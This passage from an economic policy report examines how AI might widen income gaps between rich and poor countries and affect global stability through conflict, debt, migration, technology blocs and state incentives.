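3. Investment now pays better in the rich country, so savings flow there from the poor one. The poor country has less to spend on its own machines, and its GDP falls for a time.

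The first step fits the data. Coefficient Giving, citing the same research, reports that across countries, a 1 per cent higher wage goes with roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent more robots per worker. At that rate, a country with twice the wages would have about three to eight times as many robots per worker.

The fall in GDP is temporary if robots replace all kinds of workers. If they replace only unskilled workers, a country that depends on unskilled labour may lose permanently, because the price of its exports falls. This is the only model in this section in which a poor country may end up worse off in absolute terms.

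Alonso and colleagues model only improvements in the robots. They leave out the optimists' main hope, which is that AI might raise a poor country's total factor productivity by helping its firms use machines better.

Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find a similar squeeze on capital. Advanced Asian economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately. Developing ones adopt later, and the rising cost of capital initially holds back their growth. The divergence is temporary but could last a long time. Reforms that raise productivity and skills lead to earlier adoption and larger eventual gains, consistent with Imam and Temple's argument about absorptive capacity.

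Even free AI for every firm might not close the gap between countries. *Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation* (2025) simulates this scenario for countries where officials demand bribes. In the simulation, more firms in low-income countries adopt modern technology, and the gap in machinery and equipment narrows. But the gap in output widens, because the new technology raises the output of established firms by 19.8 per cent in high-income countries and 15.0 per cent in low-income ones.

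### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

Rafael Latham-Proença of Coefficient Giving makes the largest estimate of divergence, assuming only that AI makes frontier economies grow much faster and that poor countries get the same boost some years later.

Imagine a country that follows exactly the same path as the frontier, but *D* years behind. Its income today is what frontier income was *D* years ago, so the ratio between them depends only on how much the frontier has grown since:

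*ln(frontier income ÷ follower's income) = frontier growth rate, added up over the last D years*

With a lag of ten years and frontier growth of 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the ratio is e^0.2, or about 1.2. If the frontier has been growing at 18 per cent for ten years, the right-hand side is 1.8 and the ratio is about 6. The follower is ten years behind in both cases, but each year of lag means a much larger income gap when the frontier grows faster.

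Poor countries are actually much further behind than this. At 2 per cent growth, an income ratio of 30 amounts to a lag of 170 years. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) therefore applies the lag only to the extra growth from AI and compares a developing economy with itself, with and without the delay. In this scenario, AI raises growth from 2 to 18 per cent over 15 years, an increase of 16 percentage points, and the boost arrives ten years late. The delay eventually lowers income by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5.

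The formulas also show what happens to income itself. The table starts with the $4,200 a head that the note uses for developing economies other than China, and with $60,000 for a frontier economy:

| | Income per person after 25 years |
| --- | --- |
| Developing economy, no AI boost | $8,000 |
| Developing economy, AI boost ten years late | $22,000 |
| Developing economy, AI boost without delay | $108,000 |
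| Frontier economy, AI boost without delay | $1.4 million |

With the delay, people in the developing economy are nearly three times as rich as they would have been without AI. But income at the frontier goes from 14 times theirs to about 62 times.

### Where the ten years and the 18 per cent come from

In a poor country, labour is cheaper and machines cost more to finance and keep running, so the price of machines has to fall further before firms buy them. The lag is the time this takes:

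*lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)*

The cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine cost to unit labour cost in the poor country, divided by the same ratio in the rich country. In the earlier example, a robot does the work of one person in Seattle who costs $65,000, or of four in Lilongwe who together cost $8,000. If the robot costs the same to run in both cities, Lilongwe's disadvantage is about 8. If it costs a quarter more to run in Lilongwe, the disadvantage is about 10. Machine costs then have to halve 3.3 times to overcome it, which takes ten years if they halve every three years.

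Latham-Proença checks this against history. Slow adopters got personal computers and the internet about 6 years after fast ones, and mobile phones about 8 years after. The central estimate is a few years longer than these lags because poor countries also use new technology less intensively once they have it.

The 18 per cent has much weaker support. It comes from a theoretical model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines produce half their own value in output each year and the economy invests 56 per cent of what it makes. The note says plainly that this is not an empirical estimate. The result depends heavily on it, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the number of times lower income ends up because of the lag:

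| Extra growth from AI | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5.7 points (half of human tasks automated) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 16 points (all human tasks automated) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

The top row is close to the moderate estimates. Forecasters who expect a small gap and those who expect an enormous one therefore disagree mostly about how much AI will speed up growth at the frontier.

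The bottom row also requires robots that can do most physical work, from cooking to construction. The author concedes that without such robots the main point becomes "much less important", because poor countries could sell physical work that machines cannot do. AI is improving quickly, but rich economies would also have to build the machines, power stations and factories, so the scenario allows 15 years.

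### Shorter lags, copied ideas and unfinished catch-up

One reply is that AI itself will shorten the lag. A Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find engineers might get the expertise it needs from an AI model. Very high returns to automation would also give firms a stronger reason to adopt it early than they had with tractors or telephones. Latham-Proença answers that high returns are of little help to a firm without electricity or foreign currency, and that robot makers may sell to high-wage countries first.

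In the model, faster progress also shortens the lag. If machine costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, both the takeoff and the lag take half as long. With a five-year lag, income ends up 2.2 times lower instead of 5 times lower. A sudden takeoff combined with a long lag is therefore less likely than either alone.

Strict regulation could also slow AI in rich countries while poorer ones go ahead. But the Gulf states and the richer middle-income countries, not the poorest countries, would be best placed to take advantage of this.

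The reply about ideas is stronger. A poor country that is further behind has more to copy, so it may learn faster as the frontier pulls away. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes the spread of technology this way instead of with a fixed lag:

*yearly improvement = speed of copying × (frontier level − own level)*

Applied to income, this formula gives a much smaller gap when the frontier grows fast. Suppose a country closes a tenth of the remaining distance each year. If the frontier grows steadily at rate *g*, the ratio of frontier income to the country's income settles at 1 + *g*/0.1. At 2 per cent growth the ratio is 1.2, the same as with a ten-year lag. At 18 per cent it is 2.8, compared with 6 under the ten-year lag, and it falls to 1.6 if the country copies three times as fast. Faster growth at the frontier still widens the gap, but copying limits how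 much.

How well copying works depends on what AI produces. A drug formula or a better crop variety is cheap to reproduce once someone has found it, whereas each additional robot or power station is expensive to build. Coefficient Giving expects most of the gains during the takeoff to come through expensive machines, which is the main reason it does not count on rapid catch-up afterwards.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, thinks the model is too optimistic. Many poor countries never finished adopting electricity or computers, so they were not just a fixed number of years behind. The few that did catch up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and AI may close that route. Latham-Proença accepts that a poor country might never automate as much as the frontier. If it stopped after automating half of human tasks, it would grow at 7.7 per cent while the frontier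 grew at 18 per cent, and the ratio of frontier income to its own would keep rising by about 10 per cent a year.

If AI instead gives each country only a temporary boost, the gap closes again, because the frontier returns to ordinary growth while the poorer country still has some years of its own boost left. In the central scenario, the poorer country would still have fallen behind for more than two decades before that.

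## What faster or slower catch-up would mean for global stability

A wider income gap does not by itself make a poor country unstable. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, people in a developing economy become nearly three times as rich as they would have been without AI, even though they fall much further behind rich countries. Their government would probably find it easier to repay its debts and fund its police, because its ability to do so depends on the country's own growth. The gap matters more for migration and the balance of power between states.

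Stability has at least five parts, and weak growth could affect each in a different way:

| Part of stability | What trouble looks like | How weak growth might lead to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peace at home | Civil war, organised violence | Jobless people are easier to recruit, and a poorer state can pay fewer soldiers |
| Government solvency | Missed debt payments, sudden budget cuts | Lower exports bring in fewer dollars and less tax |
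| Migration | Large, disorderly movements of people | Higher pay abroad gives people more reason to leave |
| Domestic politics | Violent protest, the end of constitutional rule | People blame the government for lost jobs |
| Relations between states | Threats, embargoes, war | Poorer states depend more on stronger ones |

Nobody has yet traced a war, a government default or a wave of emigration to generative AI. Warnings about AI and instability are inferred from evidence that automation can reduce a country's jobs and exports, and from separate evidence about the effects of such losses in the past. The closest thing to direct evidence is a study of robots in the United States and violence in Mexico.

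### Lost income and civil war

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but war also makes countries poor. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tried to isolate the effect of economic growth on war using rainfall, since drought hurts farming economies and wars do not cause droughts. In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, they found that a 5-percentage-point drop in growth raised the risk of civil conflict in the following year by about half.

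"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" (2004) linked drought to conflict using the change in rainfall from one year to the next. The economist Antonio Ciccone objected in 2011 that rainfall can drop sharply just because the previous year was unusually wet. When he used the amount of rain instead, the link disappeared.

Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014) studied changes in the world prices of countries' exports, which are a closer parallel to losing export orders to AI. They found no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even from large shocks in high-risk countries. Higher prices seemed to make existing wars shorter and less deadly, though the evidence for this was weaker. If AI has similar effects, losing call centres is unlikely to start a civil war in a peaceful country, but it might prolong a war already under way.

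These studies cover sudden shocks, but failing to catch up means decades of slow growth, which could weaken a state in ways that one bad year does not. This is much harder to test, because the things that hold back growth for decades, such as corrupt government, may also cause wars.

There is better evidence that lost income leads to violence within particular regions. *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (Boix, González-Rostani and Owen, 2026) reviews several cases. Violence rose in Colombia's coffee-growing areas when coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s. Falling maize prices pushed Mexican farmers towards growing drug crops. Crime rose in the parts of Brazil that tariff cuts hit hardest in the 1990s, and worse job prospects and public services explained 75 to 93 per cent of the increase.

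### American robots, Mexican crime and Mexican votes

Boix and colleagues then ask whether robots in the United States had the same effect. They follow Faber's method for estimating the effect of American robots on each Mexican labour market. Their proposed chain has three links:

1. American factories automate and order less from Mexico.
2. Wages and employment fall in the towns that supplied them.
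3. Drug gangs can recruit more cheaply, so they expand and fight over territory.

The first two links rest largely on Faber's data, so they do not independently confirm Faber's results. The new evidence is for the third link. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 2.8 more homicides per 100,000 people in 2018, about a tenth of Mexico's national rate, but this estimate is only borderline significant. The same increase raised an index of organised crime by 0.42 standard deviations, a much clearer result.

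The index counts references to organised crime in news reports, so it may partly measure how closely the press covers a city. The most exposed places include Ciudad Juárez, Tijuana and Reynosa, border cities that traffickers would fight over anyway. But the results hold when Boix and colleagues account for distance from the border, trafficking routes and differences between Mexican states. Property crime did not rise with exposure. This supports their explanation, because a general breakdown of order should have increased theft too.

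The paper's estimates of how homicide changed over time are less trustworthy. It reports an average of 608 homicides per 10,000 people in 2018, which would be 6 per cent of the population.

Robots installed in Mexico seem to have had the opposite effect. Places more exposed to them had fewer homicides and less organised crime. This does not show that robots reduce crime, because firms may buy robots where business is going well, but it is a reason not to treat all automation as a threat to order.

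The study also found that between 2006 and 2024, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to American robots raised the left's share of Mexico's presidential vote by about 1 percentage point and cut the right's by 0.6 points. An effect of that size would not have changed the result in 2024, when Claudia Sheinbaum of the left-wing party Morena won by more than 30 points.

In rich countries, by contrast, voters in places that lost work to robots or imports have often moved to the populist right. Boix and colleagues suggest that hostility to immigrants has less appeal in a country that sends migrants abroad. Morena instead promised higher minimum wages, cash transfers and more state control of industry. The study measures votes, so we can only infer from it that lost jobs made people want these policies. Voting for another party is also not a sign of instability, since elections exist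 partly to let people respond to bad times without violence.

AI has not yet provoked a similar reaction everywhere it threatens jobs. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by the World Bank, people in India and Nigeria were the least worried about AI among the low- and middle-income countries covered. People in Brazil and Argentina were the most worried. Indian attitudes may change if graduate hiring stays weak.

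### Graduates without jobs

Jordan, Morocco and Egypt all sell office services abroad. Unemployment in 2024 was about 21 per cent in Jordan, 13 per cent in Morocco and just under 7 per cent in Egypt, according to their statistics agencies. In Morocco it was nearly 37 per cent among people aged 15 to 24 and almost 20 per cent among people with a diploma.

The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found that people who earn less than their schooling would predict are more likely to protest. A graduate with a good job gives up more by spending a day protesting. Campante and Chor used this finding to help explain the Arab uprisings of 2011, which followed a rapid expansion of schooling in countries with few suitable jobs.

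AI could add to the number of frustrated graduates by slowing hiring in call centres and software firms. It has slowed such hiring in South Asia, but no comparable study covers these three countries. Frustration over jobs is not enough on its own to cause protests. In 2025 young Moroccans demonstrated against poor hospitals and schools while the government was spending heavily on football stadiums. The government responded by promising more money for health and education, where cheap expertise from AI might help.

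### From lost exports to unpaid debts

The chain from exports to debt is more mechanical. Suppose a country exports $21 billion of goods and services a year and owes $3 billion a year in payments on its foreign debt. It then loses $2 billion of call-centre contracts:

- Debt payments rise from 14.3 to 15.8 per cent of exports. For a country with a medium capacity to carry debt, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank treat anything above 15 per cent as a warning sign.
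- If the government used to collect 15 per cent of the lost income in tax, it has $300 million less to spend.
- If the shortage of dollars pushes the currency down by 10 per cent, each dollar of debt costs 11 per cent more in local money.

A call centre spends most of its revenue on local wages and rent, so nearly all of the $2 billion used to stay in the country. Losing $2 billion in server exports would do far less damage if imported parts made up nine tenths of the servers' value.

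Many governments could not easily absorb such a loss. In 2025 the IMF and the World Bank judged about half of the low-income countries they assess to be in debt distress or at high risk of it. But most of these countries export more raw materials than office services, so AI may affect them mainly through commodity prices.

Debt crises can bring down governments. Sri Lanka lost much of its tourist income in the pandemic, after cutting taxes in 2019. By 2022 it could not pay for enough fuel and had stopped paying its foreign debts, and protesters drove out its president. In 2024 Kenya's government tried to raise taxes to deal with its debts, but withdrew the plan after crowds stormed parliament. Both crises show what can follow when a government runs short of dollars or revenue, though AI played no part in either.

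Governments may also weaken their finances by competing for AI investment. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and cheap electricity. The World Bank warns that such offers can leave the public with much of the risk while companies keep most of the return. It also compares the AI boom to the building of American railways and telephone networks, when investors built too much and many companies failed before demand caught up. A similar crash would hurt Malaysia and Mexico, which export AI hardware.

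### Why growth may first increase emigration

Growth in a poor country can increase emigration, because the poorest people often cannot afford to leave. Raising a person's savings from $50 to $500 a year cuts the time needed to pay for a $3,000 journey from 60 years to six. Growth also brings schooling, which qualifies more people for jobs abroad.

The economist Michael Clemens (2020) studied emigration from developing countries between 1960 and 2019 and found that it rises with income at first. The increase slows at about $5,000 a head, adjusted for local prices, and reverses at about $10,000. A country that starts at $2,000 and grows by 3 per cent a year takes 54 years to reach $10,000. At 6 per cent it takes 28 years, so fast catch-up would shorten the period in which growth encourages people to leave.

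David Benček and Claas Schneiderheinze dispute this. They agree that middle-income countries send more migrants to rich countries than the poorest ones do. But when they followed the same countries over time, they found that emigration to rich countries fell as income rose. Middle-income countries may differ from poor ones in other lasting ways, such as being closer to Europe or having more people with relatives abroad.

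The two findings may differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. A good year gives people a reason to stay, but growth takes decades to change how many can read a contract in English or pay for a flight. The evidence is therefore too mixed to say whether slower catch-up would increase migration from the poorest countries. In middle-income countries, where more people can already afford to move, both sides would expect weak growth to push more of them abroad.

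Evidence from Mexico fits that expectation. Boix and colleagues found that places more exposed to American robots ended up with fewer working-age people, because people left, fewer arrived, or both. Those who left may have moved elsewhere in Mexico, so the finding does not show that robots increased migration to the United States.

A wider income gap would also give more people a reason to move to rich countries, but those countries decide how many visas to issue. If robots do more of their farm work and cleaning, employers may have less reason to lobby for foreign workers, and fewer people would then be able to move legally.

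### American and Chinese technology blocs

Relations between states are the only part of global stability where AI is already changing what governments do. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration initially, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on access to AI has 35 signatories.

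China has a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in July 2026 with 29 members, including Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan. It had 38 a month later, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes cheap open-weight models as a large part of what China offers members.

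At first, countries could deal with both America and China. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said in January that he did not want a "purity test". By August, American officials had drafted a letter telling members to "choose deliberately", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The draft says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with joining initiatives whose expectations conflict with America's. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both sides' initiatives. It was unclear when the United States would send the letter, or whether it would change the wording first.

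Trade and defence ties may lead a government to choose a side even if nobody threatens it. According to the World Bank, developing countries in Latin America send 45 per cent of their exports to the United States, while those in sub-Saharan Africa send 21 per cent to China and only 6 per cent to the United States. Most early signatories of Pax Silica had defence ties with the United States. A similar split occurred in the dispute over genetically modified crops around 2000, when countries close to the European Union tended to ratify a treaty on the crops' safety early and countries close to the United States held back.

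Members can also gain from joining. The United States has promised Panama $50 million for an AI logistics platform and is planning an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). But the zone may draw the Philippines further into the rivalry between the United States and China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that the initiative could change the region's security arrangements.

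Dependence on either country is risky. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to its newest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Even a clinic in a friendly country would have lost access. Clinics can manage with an older model, but the episode shows how quickly a government can restrict access.

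Building everything at home is rarely a good solution. The World Bank describes a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that builds its own chips and models shrinks the shared market, which raises costs for everyone and gives others a reason to do the same. It suggests that like-minded countries bargain together. If the United States demanded that countries choose one bloc, they would find it harder to protect themselves by using suppliers from both.

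There is good evidence that the two blocs exist and are competing for members, but the claim that this competition will make conflict between states more likely is only an inference. Secure supplies could also calm relations if countries no longer feared that a rival could cut them off.

### Do rulers still need workers?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) warn of an "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil states whose rulers live on oil money and neglect their people. In their argument, governments invest in people partly because people's work pays for the state. If machines do the work, that reason disappears. One can write a self-interested ruler's choice as an inequality:

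*extra tax from healthier, better-schooled workers + value of a lower risk of revolt > cost of schools and clinics*

The ruler pays for services only while the gains from more productive workers and a lower risk of revolt exceed the cost. AI could shrink the first gain by replacing workers and the second by making revolt easier to prevent.

In most poor countries the first term is unlikely to shrink soon, because AI could automate few of the jobs there. If AI makes many other workers more productive, rulers gain more from keeping them healthy. AI also differs from oil because an oil state earns money from a resource it owns, while a country that rents foreign AI pays a foreign supplier. Its ruler may therefore have no new income to replace the lost taxes.

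Even the evidence on oil is disputed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth is associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Rulers who face real elections have another reason to serve people whose work they do not need.

AI surveillance is a more immediate concern, and at least 75 countries were using it by 2019. Research cited by the World Bank found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import facial recognition and similar tools, especially after unrest, and that the tools then reduce further unrest. Fewer protests don't necessarily mean greater stability, because people who cannot protest may be just as angry, and the government is less likely to learn what is wrong.

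AI can also help citizens watch the state. In Ukraine, an anti-corruption group uses machine learning to find suspicious government contracts and sends complaints to regulators. Since 2017 it has reviewed thousands of tenders. This works because outsiders can see the data and regulators will take up complaints. Many of the countries that buy surveillance cameras do not meet both conditions.

### The risks of success

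Fast growth can also cause violence, depending on who gets the money. The same research on Colombia that linked falling coffee prices to violence found that rising oil prices increased it in oil regions. Coffee employs many people, so a higher price makes farm work more attractive than fighting, whereas a higher oil price creates few jobs and mainly gives armed groups more to steal. AI's demand for minerals could likewise increase violence where mines need few workers and the state is weak.

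Trade can have mixed effects on violence even when it brings jobs. One study that Boix and colleagues cite found less cartel violence where avocado exports grew. Another found that free trade with the United States increased violence in Mexico, because cheaper transport made smuggling routes more valuable and gangs fought over them.

Catch-up growth shifts military power between countries. If a country keeps spending 2 per cent of its output on its armed forces, its military budget doubles when its economy does. Some scholars of international relations argue that war becomes more likely when a rising power approaches a dominant one in strength. Graham Allison counted 16 such cases over 500 years. Twelve ended in war, but the United States overtook Britain without one. Critics dispute how Allison chose the cases, and 16 are too few to yield a reliable probability.

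Most countries that catch up will never rival the United States or China, but they may outgrow a neighbour. India's economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's. If India grew by 7 per cent a year and Pakistan by 3 per cent, India's economy would be about 21 times the size of Pakistan's after 20 years. Pakistan might then avoid a war it could not win, or rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons. India has signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO.
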